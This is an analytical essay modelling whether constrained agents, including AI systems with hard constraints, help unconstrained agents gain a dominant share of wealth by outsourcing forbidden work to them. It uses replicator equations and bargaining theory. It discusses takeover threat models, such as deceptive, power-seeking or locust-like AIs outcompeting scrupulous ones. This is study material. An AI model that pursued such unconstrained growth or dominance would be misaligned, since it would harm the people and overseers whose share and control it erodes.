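# Does Buying from Agents without Moral Constraints Help Them Take Over in the Long Run?

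## The question and where it comes from

In economics and the study of AI, an agent is anything that pursues goals and controls resources, such as a person, a firm, a state, or software that trades on someone's behalf. Many agents have rules against doing certain things, even when doing them would benefit them. Such an agent can often pay another agent that has no such rule to do the thing instead. Over many purchases, these payments might change who holds most of the wealth.

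Suppose a trader, A, refuses to lie. A wants a competitor's price list, which is worth 100 to it, but the only way to get the list is to pose as a customer. B is willing to do this, which would take time and risk that it values at 40. A pays B 70 for the job, so each gains 30. B then spends its 30 on making more agents like itself, by opening a branch if it is a firm or by renting computers to run more copies if it is software. The new agents are also willing to lie and are looking for customers.

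A is a *constrained* agent, which means it will not itself do certain acts even when they are profitable. B is *unconstrained*, which means only that it lacks A's constraint. B may keep all its contracts and refuse other things that A does routinely. Paying B to do what A will not do is *outsourcing*. The *surplus* of a trade is the total gain to buyer and seller compared with no trade, which here is 100 − 40 = 60. The *seller's cut*, θ, is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the unconstrained seller, here one half. The *reinvestment rate* is the fraction of a gain that an agent puts into further growth instead of consuming, which for B is 1 in this story.

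A type's *share* is the fraction of total wealth, or of total population, that agents of that type hold. Suppose A's type starts with 900 and B's with 100, so B's type has a 10% share, and A and B each gain 30 from a bargain. If A consumes its gain while B reinvests, B's type ends with 130 out of 1,030, or 12.6%. If both reinvest, it ends with 130 out of 1,060, or 12.3%. But if B's type starts with 900 and A's with 100, and both reinvest, the share of B's type falls from 90% to 87.7%. So we can infer very little about shares from the seller getting richer.

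The question is whether, over many rounds, buying from unconstrained agents raises their share above what it would have been if the two types had never traded. The comparison with no trade matters because unconstrained agents might be growing faster anyway. Call the difference in growth rates without trade the *growth gap*, d. Suppose B's type would have climbed from 10% to 30% without trade, but climbs only to 20% with it. Trade has then protected A's type, even though someone who saw only the purchases and the rising share would blame the purchases for the rise.

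### Two neighbouring questions

Whether A does wrong by buying is a separate question. Someone can think that hiring a liar is as bad as lying without expecting the purchase to change who holds the wealth in a century, or can fear that change while thinking the purchase innocent.

The content of A's rule does affect whether A and B can trade, though. If A objects to this lie whoever tells it, B has nothing to sell. A has a reason to buy only if the rule forbids A to tell the lie but doesn't object to B telling it. Philosophers call rules that forbid certain acts whatever the result *deontological constraints*, and many versions of them cover only the agent's own conduct. AI developers now write something similar into their systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a short list of "hard constraints" for high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in. *Moral AI and the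 Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) points out that OpenAI has platform-level rules that neither developers nor users can override, Google lets developers adjust some filters but always blocks certain core harms, and xAI puts more weight on user control. A population of agents with different constraints therefore already exists.

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a more attractive kind of exchange between people with different moral views. They swap goods or services so that each side thinks the world has become better, or thinks it has met its own obligations better. Outsourcing requires less, because A need only believe that it has kept its rule.

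The other related question is how much scruples slow an agent's growth, if at all, when the two types do not trade. Hendrycks (2023) argued pessimistically in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AIs willing to be deceptive, power-seeking and immoral "will propagate faster". His argument uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The first two are easy to grant for software. So is the third in general, but it does not specify which variants spread faster, and Hendrycks's pessimism depends on that.

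There is a little evidence on the other side. *MemeEconomy* (2026) reports a tournament in which ten language-model agents chose content to post and competed for karma, the points that posts earn on the forum site Reddit. The agents with the fewest harmful picks finished at the top. Nine of the ten would have ended with more karma if each harmful pick had instead earned that agent's average for harmless content. This estimate is probably somewhat generous to harmless content, because the tournament penalized agents for crowding into the same forum, and a general switch to harmless content could have increased crowding. Harmful picks were also risky because posts could be removed. Scruples may therefore hold agents back very little, or even help them, where someone polices harmful behavior, but the tournament provides little evidence about places where nobody does.

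### The strategy-stealing assumption

The concern with long-run shares comes mostly from writing about the far future. In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), described what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is roughly that if a strategy wins long-run influence for agents with one set of values, agents with other values and similar resources can copy it and win about as much. The influence has to be *flexible*, meaning that it consists of resources the owner can later use for any purpose.

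The name "strategy-stealing" comes from combinatorial game theory. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, one can prove that the second player has no winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then follow that strategy herself, so both players would be sure to win, which is impossible. Christiano uses the idea much more loosely. He presented it as a crude approximation, in which the contest over the future is a game that treats equally powerful players alike.

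The usual illustration compares a utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, with an agent that wants only paperclips. Both first need energy, computers, allies and security, so they act the same way until they use what they have gathered. If that is right, a group that starts with 99% of the resources can expect to end with about 99% of the influence, whatever the holders of the other 1% value.

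However, an agent must be willing as well as able to copy a strategy. Suppose the fastest way to get rich is through fraud or extortion. An agent with no scruples about how it acquires resources can use these methods, but an agent with a rule against them won't, even if it is able to. The contest is then no longer symmetric, and the unscrupulous agent could pull ahead.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, put deontological constraints on his list of ways the assumption can fail. The rest of the list helps to show what kind of failure this is:

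- The most competitive strategies might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which one side counts as a loss and the other does not.
- One side may have to protect something fragile, such as biological humans.
- Some agents may not care whether their successors keep their values, and so save the expense of making sure.
- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
- Agents that reflect less may move faster, even when they are making mistakes by their own lights.

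Carlsmith worried most about agents that want only to grow and consume, whose values he called locust-like. Such an agent would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, unlike a paperclip maker, which wants to use the galaxy.

When a listener pressed him, Carlsmith conceded that such lists involve a bit of a cheat, because whoever writes them chooses the rival. A rival with its own rule against fraud gains nothing when fraud is profitable. The exception for scruples therefore holds only against agents that lack the particular scruple, so "unconstrained" has to be a relative term.

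Carlsmith also distinguished failures of strategy-stealing from contests that leave everyone worse off, such as arms races. In an arms race, all the parties would prefer to stop, which gives them something to agree on. Outsourcing doesn't fit neatly into either category. Both parties gain from each deal, so neither wants to stop. Any harm would come from the accumulated effect of many deals and fall on all constrained agents, including those who never bought anything. A single buyer would keep its whole gain and bear only a small part of the loss.

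Trade also changes how much the exception matters. A cannot steal B's strategy, but it can pay B to carry it out. If competition among sellers pushes the price of the list down to B's cost of 40, A gets the entire surplus and loses nothing on that job by keeping its rule. If B can charge the full 100, A gains nothing and its payment funds B's next branch. Outsourcing can therefore remove most of the disadvantage of having a scruple, or it can strengthen the rival. It cannot remove all of the disadvantage, because some strategies are not for hire. An agent that can seize a territory has little reason to hand it over for a fee.

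Neither Christiano's post nor Carlsmith's talk works out how trade between the two kinds of agent affects their shares. Christiano came closest in a reply under his post, where he worried that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He distinguished this from people dropping out of the competition and so leaving such AIs a larger share. A purchase also transfers resources, as in the first case, but the buyer gets back something it values more than what it paid.

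When the same exchange of comments turned to reinvestment, Christiano suggested that AI systems which care more than people do about the long run might get a one-time advantage from it, without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai, a frequent critic in these discussions, answered that even a one-time advantage could cause much of the universe's potential value to be lost. Purchases are repeated, so any advantage sellers gained from them would recur, and it would compound if they reinvested.

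### Two ways of being outcompeted

"Taking over" can mean two things, which Bostrom distinguished in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which some agents, which he called *eudaemonic*, keep consciousness, play, friendship and the other things that make life worth living, while others give these up to be more efficient. In the first sense, the efficient agents gradually obtain the eudaemonic agents' resources, until the eudaemonic agents have none left and go extinct. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of the wealth.

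Bostrom's distinction also applies to constrained agents, which differ from his eudaemonic agents but likewise give up some growth for the sake of something else. (He uses "outsourcing" in a different sense, for minds that hand over their own functions, such as arithmetic or language, to specialised modules.) In the example of the price list, nobody took anything from A. A grew richer, from 900 to 930 if it reinvested, but its share still fell. Outsourcing therefore threatens A, at first, only with the second kind of defeat.

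Bostrom thought this would still be a disaster, because the efficient agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that the others could have put to better use. Even if property were perfectly secure, the faster-growing type would get to most of the resources that nobody owns yet first. He also doubted that a shrinking minority could keep its property forever against much stronger neighbours. If it lost that property, the second kind of defeat would turn into the first. His remedy, a single authority able to set the terms of competition for everyone, is a separate question.

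But Bostrom himself points out that agents that reduce one's fraction of the total, such as property-owning robots without feelings, can be good to have around if they increase the total enough. If everything already has an owner and the law is enforced, A should prefer 930 in a richer world to 900 in a poorer one. A falling share harms A when relative strength decides who gets what, as in a war or a race for unclaimed land. Someone who expects no such contests has much less reason to care about the question.

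How fast sellers can multiply also matters. Human firms and families take years to turn profits into more firms and people. Bostrom noted that uploads (minds copied from brains into computers) and AIs could reproduce almost instantly, and that an upload population might double in days or less. Such a seller could turn its share of the surplus from a trade into new sellers within a week.

### Where evidence could come from

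No one has tested the question directly by letting constrained agents buy services their constraints forbid them to perform from unconstrained agents over many generations, then measuring each type's share of the population. Research on separate parts of the mechanism is easier to find.

One step in the argument is that profitable agents become more numerous. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set twenty language-model agents to solve arithmetic problems for pay. The agents ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Whenever one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a mutated copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a market that charged agents for every token (roughly, every word fragment) they produced, the descendants of a single founder made up 93% of the population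 on average after 25 rounds, compared with 32% under random replacement. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although this market neither rewarded nor punished it, because terse agents saved money but were bad at arithmetic. These agents had few if any scruples and did not trade with each other, but the result suggests that a successful seller's copies would spread all of its traits, including ones that no customer paid for.

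The nearest formal model is Ao and Wu's. Pairs of people meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both do better if both cooperate but each does better still by cheating. Each person first picks an AI to act for them, and the other side can see which. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can do either. Some people are selfish, and others would cooperate if they trusted the other side to do so. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, cooperation without any AI requires at least half the population to be of this second, cooperative type. The moral AI makes a promise to cooperate credible, so some cooperation appears even when that share is lower. But selfish people exploit those who use the moral AI, earn more, and become more common. The cooperative type shrinks to one sixth of the population, by which point nobody uses the moral AI.

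Ao and Wu then let people refuse to deal after seeing the other side's AI. In one equilibrium everybody, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI and turns away anyone who hasn't, and the selection pressure disappears, but in other equilibria it remains. The option to refuse is relevant to buyers with scruples. The main result is harder to apply to purchases, where both sides gain, because in this model the unconstrained side profits by exploiting the constrained side. The effect could even go in the opposite direction.

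The rest of the evidence has to come from growth models and from analogies to bacteria that exchange nutrients, laboratory experiments in which people hire others to lie for them, and historical trades in which buyers with a moral objection dealt for generations with sellers who didn't share it.

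## How one trade changes relative growth: a worked model

The small model below, built for this question from standard parts, illustrates when purchases raise unconstrained agents' share and when they lower it. It has not been fitted to data, and its percentages are arbitrary.

U is the total wealth of the unconstrained agents, and C is the total wealth of the constrained agents. The unconstrained agents' share of total wealth is x = U/(U + C). Constrained agents buy, unconstrained agents sell, and no agent changes type.

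### From growth rates to shares

Suppose U is 100 and C is 900, and in one year U grows by 5% and C by 3%. The two groups end with 105 and 927, so x rises from 10% to just under 10.2%. The general rule, for short periods, is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (growth rate of U − growth rate of C).

The left side is how fast the share changes. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the groups are equal and tiny when either has nearly everything. A gap of two percentage points in growth rates adds half a point a year to a share of 50%, but only about a fiftieth of a point to a share of 1%. A small group can therefore grow faster than everyone else for a long time before anyone notices.

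This is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker (1978) and Zeeman (1979) introduced into evolutionary game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives it for strategies in a game. Each strategy's proportion in the next generation is its current proportion multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. If the changes between generations are small, this rule becomes a differential equation like the one above. The derivation also assumes a large population where everyone meets each strategy in proportion to how common it is.

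For shares of wealth, the equation follows by arithmetic from the two groups' growth rates, so all the doubtful assumptions are in those rates. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, complained that people who model how traders learn from each other use the equation by default, perhaps only because game theorists have always used it. That complaint is fair for models of imitation, where the equation is a guess about how people copy one another.

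The same rule is simpler in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The log-odds are about −2.2 at a share of 10%, 0 at 50%, and about +2.2 at 90%. Since x/(1 − x) equals U/C, the log-odds change each year by exactly the difference between the growth rates. If that difference is constant, the log-odds follow a straight line over time.

Epidemiologists use this line to measure how fast a new virus variant is displacing older ones. They plot the log-odds of the variant's frequency over time, and the slope is its growth advantage, as *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* explains. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* (Gill, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a public Canadian notebook that estimates this advantage for variants of the Covid virus. A variant with an advantage of 0.1 a day goes from 10% to 90% of cases in 44 days. With a growth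 gap of 1% a year, unconstrained agents would take 439 years to make the same rise.

### Dividing one surplus

Now let the groups make a trade that creates a surplus S. The sellers get θS and the buyers get (1 − θ)S, and for the moment both reinvest everything. The trade adds θS/U to the sellers' growth and (1 − θ)S/C to the buyers' growth. The unconstrained share rises if the first number is larger, and a line of algebra reduces this to

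θ > x.

A group that holds 10% of the wealth gains share whenever it gets more than 10% of the new wealth. In the price list example, B took half of the surplus, so B's type gained share when it held 10% of the wealth and lost share when it held 90%. The size of the surplus affects how far the share moves, but not in which direction.

An equal split, which most people would call fair, thus favours whichever group is poorer. If unconstrained agents are a small minority today, almost any trade they would accept raises their share of wealth a little. To keep a seller with 1% of the wealth from gaining share, buyers would have to give it no more than 1% of the surplus. But a fixed split that raises the sellers' share early on will lower it once they hold a larger fraction of the wealth than they get of the surplus. Extrapolating from the early trades would therefore give the wrong long-run result.

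### Many trades and a growth gap

To follow the shares over many years, the model needs a rule for how much surplus there is. Suppose that in each year it is

S = σ × U × C/(U + C),

where σ (sigma) measures how much the two groups have to offer each other. One way to arrive at this is to imagine that every unit of wealth goes looking for deals at random. A unit of constrained wealth then finds an unconstrained partner a fraction x of the time, so the number of deals between the groups is proportional to C × x, which is C × U/(U + C).

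Economists who study trade between countries use the same form. If there were no transport costs or borders and everyone bought goods in the same proportions, one country's sales to another would equal the seller's output times the buyer's spending, divided by the world total. Anderson (2010), in *The Gravity Model*, derives this as a benchmark for real trade, which falls with distance. Once distance is included, equations of this type usually account for 80–90% of the variation in trade flows. But these equations describe the volume of ordinary trade, and applying them to the surplus from forbidden work is a large extrapolation.

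Anderson infers that small countries trade more, relative to their size, than large ones. The same pattern holds in this model, where the surplus per unit of wealth is σ(1 − x) for the sellers and σx for the buyers. A tiny group surrounded by potential partners gets close to the full σ, while a group that owns nearly everything has hardly anyone to trade with, so trade adds almost nothing to its growth.

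The sellers' growth from trade is therefore θσ(1 − x), and the buyers' is (1 − θ)σx. Subtracting the second from the first leaves σ(θ − x). Adding the growth gap d, which is there with or without trade, gives the yearly change in the log-odds of x:

d + σ(θ − x).

Without trade only d remains, and if it is positive, x creeps up towards 100%. With trade, the second term helps the unconstrained while x is below θ and holds them back once x is above θ. The share stops moving when the two terms cancel, at

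x* = θ + d/σ.

If x* comes out at 100% or more, there is no resting point and the unconstrained share goes to 100% anyway. The constrained keep a lasting share when

σ(1 − θ) > d.

When constrained agents are almost gone, nearly everyone they meet is a potential supplier, so trade adds about σ(1 − θ) to their growth. It adds almost nothing to the growth of unconstrained agents, who rarely meet a customer. If the constrained agents' gain exceeds the growth they lose by keeping their moral constraints, they grow faster than the unconstrained and recover.

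*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) already used this algebra to explain why markets never get rid of bad traders. Disciplined traders profit from the mistakes of people who trade on emotion or rules of thumb, while those people benefit because disciplined traders keep prices sensible and are there to trade with. Each type does better when the other is common. Zhang proved that, if the difference in costs is moderate, the market ends at the same mixture of the two types whatever mixture it starts from. The equations match ours term by term, with sellers of forbidden work in place of disciplined traders and buyers in place of the others. So x* also doesn't depend on the starting value of x, provided both types exist.

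### Worked numbers

Let d be 1% a year and σ be 4% a year. The surplus is then at most 1% of total wealth a year, when the two groups are equally rich. If the unconstrained start with 10% of the wealth, their share develops like this:

| | Year 100 | Year 220 | Year 500 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 23% | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| Sellers get none of the surplus (θ = 0) | 15% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
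| Sellers get half (θ = 0.5) | 44% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Sellers get nine tenths (θ = 0.9) | 69% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

With an equal split, the unconstrained reach a 50% share after about 122 years, compared with about 220 years without trade. Their share is larger with trade for the first three centuries, until the curves cross at about 70%. Without trade, their share passes 75% after about 330 years and keeps rising, but with trade it never reaches 75%.

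Whether that helps the constrained agents depends on when shares matter. If an irreversible event happens in year 220, such as a race for unclaimed territory that the richer side wins, the equal split leaves them with a 35% share instead of 50%. If no such event happens for a thousand years, the equal split keeps their share from falling almost to zero.

Trade also makes the constrained richer in absolute terms at every date. By year 220 in the equal-split case, compounded gains have made the constrained about 6.6 times as rich as they would have been without trade, and the unconstrained about 12 times as rich.

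When sellers get nothing, trade protects the constrained from the first day, but the unconstrained still rise from 10% to 25% because they were already growing faster. If sellers take a 90% cut, the unconstrained take over, because the constrained keep only 0.4% a year of growth from trade, too little to offset the 1% gap. With these numbers, the dividing line is a cut of 75%.

Even when the unconstrained get a cut of nine tenths, trade slightly slows the growth of their share once they hold more than 90% of the wealth. After about nine centuries, the constrained have a larger share than they would have had without trade, but by then it is less than 0.1%.

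Only the ratio of d to σ affects where the share settles. If we multiply both by 100 to represent software that copies itself quickly, the share still settles at 75%, but unconstrained agents reach 50% in about 15 months instead of 122 years.

The growth gap d might also be zero or negative. If scruples don't affect growth, d is 0 and the unconstrained share settles at θ, so sellers who always get half of the surplus end up with half of the wealth. If scruples raise growth, as they seem to have done in the MemeEconomy tournament, d is negative and the unconstrained share would shrink toward zero without trade. Purchases can keep it above zero. With d at −1% and an equal split of the surplus, it settles at 25%.

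So if both sides reinvest equally and buyers get some of the surplus, purchases cannot cause a complete takeover that would not have happened anyway. But they can make most of a takeover happen sooner, and they can sustain a type that would otherwise have disappeared.

### What the buyers do with their gain

So far, buyers have put every penny of their gain back into growth. Suppose instead that they reinvest only a fraction r of what they gain from trade, while sellers still reinvest everything. The buyers' growth from trade falls to r(1 − θ)σx, and the condition for their survival becomes

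rσ(1 − θ) > d.

With the numbers above and an equal split, the unconstrained share goes to 100% if buyers reinvest half of their gain or less. If they reinvest 80%, it settles at about 83%.

If buyers consume their whole gain, trade adds to the sellers' growth but not to their own, at every value of x. The unconstrained then reach a 50% share in 90 years instead of 122, and their share keeps rising. It rises even if d is zero, when shares would stay constant without trade. In that case, the purchases alone take the unconstrained from 10% to 50% in about 154 years and to 90% in about 660. This is the clearest support in the model for the fear that buying from unscrupulous agents helps them take over.

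How much sellers reinvest affects how fast the shares change and where they settle, but not the survival condition, because sellers gain almost nothing from trade when customers are rare. If sellers reinvested none of their profits and buyers reinvested all of theirs, an equal split would leave the unconstrained agents with 50% instead of 75%.

The effect on relative growth depends heavily on what the buyer gets. When A buys a competitor's price list, it makes a higher profit, which it can invest. People who pay for a pleasure that their own rules forbid them to produce get only the pleasure. If they would otherwise have invested the money, their wealth falls by the whole price, so r is in effect below zero. The purchase may still be sensible because they enjoy it, but the enjoyment doesn't increase their share of wealth.

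Economists have found a similar gap when studying whether markets favour agents who choose well. Blume and Easley (2007) reviewed this work in *Market Competition and Selection* and concluded that market selection depends on the expected growth of a trader's share of wealth, to which saving contributes directly. They describe an economy in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders may respond by consuming more now and saving less, which is the best choice for them but slowly removes them from the market. Blume and Easley also cite Dutta and Radner's result that firms that maximise the expected value of dividends to their owners keep so little in reserve that a run of losses almost certainly bankrupts them eventually.

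A difference in thrift can have the same effect without any trade in forbidden work. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient households would end up owning all the capital in an economy. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for an economy where households cannot borrow, and showed that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. If unconstrained agents are more patient with all of their income, that difference is part of d, and the buyers need a larger gain from trade to offset it.

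### Other rules for the size of the surplus

The product rule for the surplus is a convenient assumption. The condition for a single trade, θ > x, does not depend on it, but the long-run results might.

Suppose the surplus depends only on how much the buyers can spend, so that S = σC, as might happen in a market where sellers can always expand to meet demand. The log-odds of x then change at the rate d + σ(θ/x − 1), and the share settles at θσ/(σ − d) if that is below 100%. The buyers again survive if σ(1 − θ) > d. With an equal split, the unconstrained settle at 67%, a bit lower than before, but they get there faster. Sellers with 10% of the wealth have customers with nine times as much, so they grow by 18% a year from trade alone, and their share reaches 50% in about 64 years. If sellers get none of the surplus, their share shrinks to nothing, because the buyers' gain of 4% a year exceeds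 the gap d.

If the surplus depends only on how much work the sellers can do, so that S = σU, the sellers' share settles at (d + σθ)/(d + σ). This is below 100% as long as buyers get some of the surplus, so the constrained never lose completely. The sellers' share settles at 60% if the surplus is split equally, and at 92% if sellers take nine tenths of it.

The rule becomes unrealistically favorable to the constrained as their share of wealth shrinks. When they hold one thousandth of the total, the whole unconstrained economy still works for them under the rule, and with an equal split they would gain almost twenty times their own wealth every year. No group that small could use so many services, let alone profit so much from them. At some point the group's size has to limit the surplus, and the survival condition then applies again.

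The product rule and the buyers' rule give the same answer about survival because a very small constrained group gets σ(1 − θ) under both. The result could fail under a rule that gives small groups less than that. Anderson mentions fixed costs as a likely reason why many pairs of countries do not trade with each other at all. If setting up a service for constrained customers has a fixed cost, sellers may stop offering it when too few of those customers are left. The constrained would then keep a stable share as long as they stayed above some minimum, but would vanish if a bad century pushed them below it.

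### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is violence. In the model, the unconstrained take only what the constrained agree to give, but agents willing to lie for money may also be willing to steal. Suppose thieves find their victims in the same random way that sellers find customers, and that a small constrained group among them would lose 0.5% of its wealth a year. This adds 0.5% to d, which raises the resting point in the equal-split example from 75% to 87.5%. If the losses reach 1% a year, the constrained disappear. A modest amount of theft can therefore cancel the protection that a fairly generous trade gives the constrained.

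Ao and Wu's basic model includes only this hostile kind of interaction. Their variations suggest that small flaws in a constraint can matter too. A moral AI that occasionally lets its user cheat can be more attractive, so people may keep using it when cooperative people are scarcer, and selection against cooperative people can go further. The mathematics changes more drastically if both types damage each other. Zhang found that the resting point then becomes a tipping point, and whichever type starts above it takes the whole market.

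Agents also change their values. A constrained firm may get a new owner who drops the rule, or the people who run it may get used to what they pay for. If 1% of constrained wealth becomes unconstrained this way each year, that is also enough to remove the constrained in the equal-split example. Conversely, if even a small fraction of unconstrained agents adopt the constraint every year, the constrained can never vanish, however bad their terms of trade. Ao and Wu deliberately leave aside the possibility that delegating weakens people's morals, and look only at which people become more common.

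The replicator equation can only enlarge or shrink types that already exist, so a type with no wealth stays at zero forever. In real markets, new agents enter. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, mutation could bring back a trait that had died out. Entry can also change who ends up with capital. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, added a stream of newcomers with no wealth to a Ramsey-style economy. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient agents still end up with all the capital or some of the less patient agents keep part of it. Public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

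The model also leaves out luck. Every group gets its average return every year, but a small group in the real world can have ten bad years in a row and disappear before its advantage in trade can make up for the losses.

Finally, d, σ and θ are fixed in the model, and all constrained agents buy. In practice some would refuse and get none of the gain. Sellers' bargaining power depends on how many of them compete for the same customers, so θ could change as one group grows. The survival condition depends on the value of θ when constrained agents are few, which may be very different from its value today.

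## Who gets the gain from the trade

The growth model took the seller's cut θ as given. In practice, the buyer and seller negotiate it, and the result depends mostly on how well each could do without the other.

### One buyer and one seller

Under a rule the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side gets its *no-deal payoff*, which is what it would have if the talks failed, plus a share of the surplus. The shares are equal if the two sides are equally good at bargaining. In the price-list example, both no-deal payoffs are 0, because without a deal A doesn't get the list, and B earns nothing but avoids the time and risk it values at 40. If they split the surplus of 60 equally, A pays 70, which covers B's 40 and leaves it a gain of 30.

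This doesn't explain why one side might get more than half. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, derived an answer from the haggling itself. Two parties take turns to propose a split, and each refusal costs time. Suppose money tomorrow is worth 90% as much to A as money today, and 95% as much to B, so B is more patient. When B makes an offer, it has to leave A only as much as A would get by refusing and making its own offer a day later. A reasons about B in the same way, and only one pair of offers fits both calculations. If B goes first, its fraction of the surplus is

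(1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.69,

so A pays about 81. B would still get about 66% if A went first. If B went first but was no more patient than A, it would get only 53%. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that when delay between offers becomes negligible, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, with payoffs that take impatience into account.

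Rubinstein also solved a version where each round of bargaining costs each side a fixed sum. If the side with the lower cost goes first, it gets the whole gain, however small the difference in costs. So θ could be close to 0 or equal to 1 for reasons that have little to do with the work.

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, observes that poor parties are usually more eager for a quick deal, and concludes that trade agreements between rich and poor countries can benefit both and still widen the gap between them. If sellers behave the same way, θ is low while they are poor and rises as they prosper. If it rises faster than their share does, the resting point in the growth model turns into a tipping point. Fast growth has the opposite effect, though, because a seller that can double its money in a week loses more from a day's haggling than a buyer whose money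 sits in a bank.

### The scruple as a bargaining weakness

Suppose instead that A had no scruple and could get the list itself at a cost of 60, more than B's 40 because A is worse at lying. Without a deal, A's payoff would be 100 − 60 = 40, so it would pay B at most 60. B would accept no less than 40, and splitting the difference would give a price of 50. With the scruple, A pays 70, which is 20 more, and B's profit triples from 10 to 30.

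In Nash's account, however, θ is one half in both cases. B gets more because A now needs B more, which has raised the surplus from dealing with B from 20 to 60, and B still gets half of it.

Nash's rule may also exaggerate the weakness, because it gives weight to threats that nobody would carry out. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued that an alternative affects the deal only if the bargainer would really take it, and their experimental results fit this prediction well. In Muthoo's example, an employee who earns £65,001 demands a raise because another firm has offered him £65,000. The employer can ignore him. By the same reasoning, if A can do the job for 60, B has to lower its price from 70 to 60, but no further. If the job would cost A 80, A would not carry out a threat to do it, and the price is 70 with or without the scruple. A scruple therefore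 weakens only those buyers who could otherwise do the work for less than the going price, and people who hire specialists often can't.

People also respond to these alternatives less than theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) varied what each bargainer would get without an agreement, and found that demands changed only about half as much as predicted. At that rate, the scruple would raise the price in the first example by about 10 instead of 20. The subjects were human, and bargaining software might follow the theory more closely.

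Some scruples strengthen the buyer's bargaining position. Suppose A finds even paying for a lie distasteful, and would give up 20 to avoid it. The list is then worth only 80 to A, and an equal split puts the price at 60. In money, which is what counts for growth, A gains 40 and B gains 20, so B's share of the original surplus of 60 falls to a third. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a deliberate version of this, in which union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to. Muthoo generalizes that the side that would lose more by backing down gets the better deal. A published rule never to pay more than 50 for forbidden work might do the same for A, as long as B believed it. But if B has made an equally firm promise to accept no less than 60, there is no deal.

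### Many sellers

If a second seller would do the job for 45, B has to undercut it, so the price falls to about 45 and B's cut falls to 5/60, or 8%. A single rival whose cost is also 40 is enough to reduce the cut to zero, provided A can compare offers and trust both sellers to do the work. A can no longer threaten to do the job itself, but it can now threaten to hire somebody else, which is better because A's own cost was 60.

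Many sellers have some qualms, which can keep the price above cost. Suppose buyers want 100 lists. Sixty sellers would each supply one for 40. The rest have the same costs but dislike lying enough to want 55. The price has to reach 55 to fill the last 40 jobs, so the sellers with no qualms get 55 too. They make 15 each, which is 25% of the gain from the trade.

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, observed both higher pay for immoral work and sorting of workers into it in laboratory labour markets. Wages depended on the lowest pay workers said they would accept and on the demand for labour, which the experimenters controlled. In one condition, the job required a dishonest statement and reduced a donation to a good cause. In another, the job was almost the same but involved no lie and no harm. The dishonest job paid more, and the difference persisted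 as workers gained experience of the market. People who had shown less concern about acting immorally got more of the dishonest jobs, but no more of the neutral ones.

In a second experiment, Schneider and colleagues fixed the number of jobs, so that refusing one could not prevent harm, and let workers reduce the harm at their own expense. Someone who cared only about results would therefore have wanted the job. Morally motivated workers still tended to avoid it, which suggests that their scruples, like A's, were about their own involvement. Outside the laboratory, Swiss industries that people rated as immoral paid higher wages, even after the researchers controlled for many worker and job characteristics, although such industries may differ in other ways.

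The premium should shrink if unscrupulous sellers multiply. Once 100 sellers are willing to get a list for 40, no buyer has to pay 55. Adam Smith made a similar prediction in 1776 about opera singers and dancers, whose work was then disreputable. He wrote that if opinion changed, more people would apply, and "the competition would quickly reduce the price of their labour". So the sellers' success tends to reduce their share of the gain. Where sellers really compete, this probably outweighs any advantage from the patience that comes with their wealth, because a patient seller still loses the job to a cheaper one. θ should then be lowest when nearly everyone is unconstrained, which is when constrained agents most need it to be low.

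### When competition fails

If there are only a few sellers, they may see that undercutting each other hurts them all, and the price then rises back towards what a single seller could get. A seller with other customers also keeps earning while it negotiates. Muthoo calls such income an *inside option* and shows that it strengthens the bargaining position of whichever side has more of it.

Secrecy can leave A with one seller even when thousands of people would do the job. A can't advertise for someone to pose as a customer, and a stranger who offers might be an informer. So B, whom A already knows, can charge more than B could in an open market.

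After the job, B can also demand money for its silence, but this threat may be worth less than it seems. Muthoo imagines a corrupt policeman catching a thief who has stolen a million dollars. They split the money equally however long the prison sentence would be, because the thief knows the policeman would gain nothing by reporting him. Likewise, B can't charge more merely because exposure would ruin A. To charge more, B needs to gain something from exposing A, such as a reward from the competitor whose prices it took. But this reasoning covers a single encounter, and a seller with many customers might expose one of them to frighten the others.

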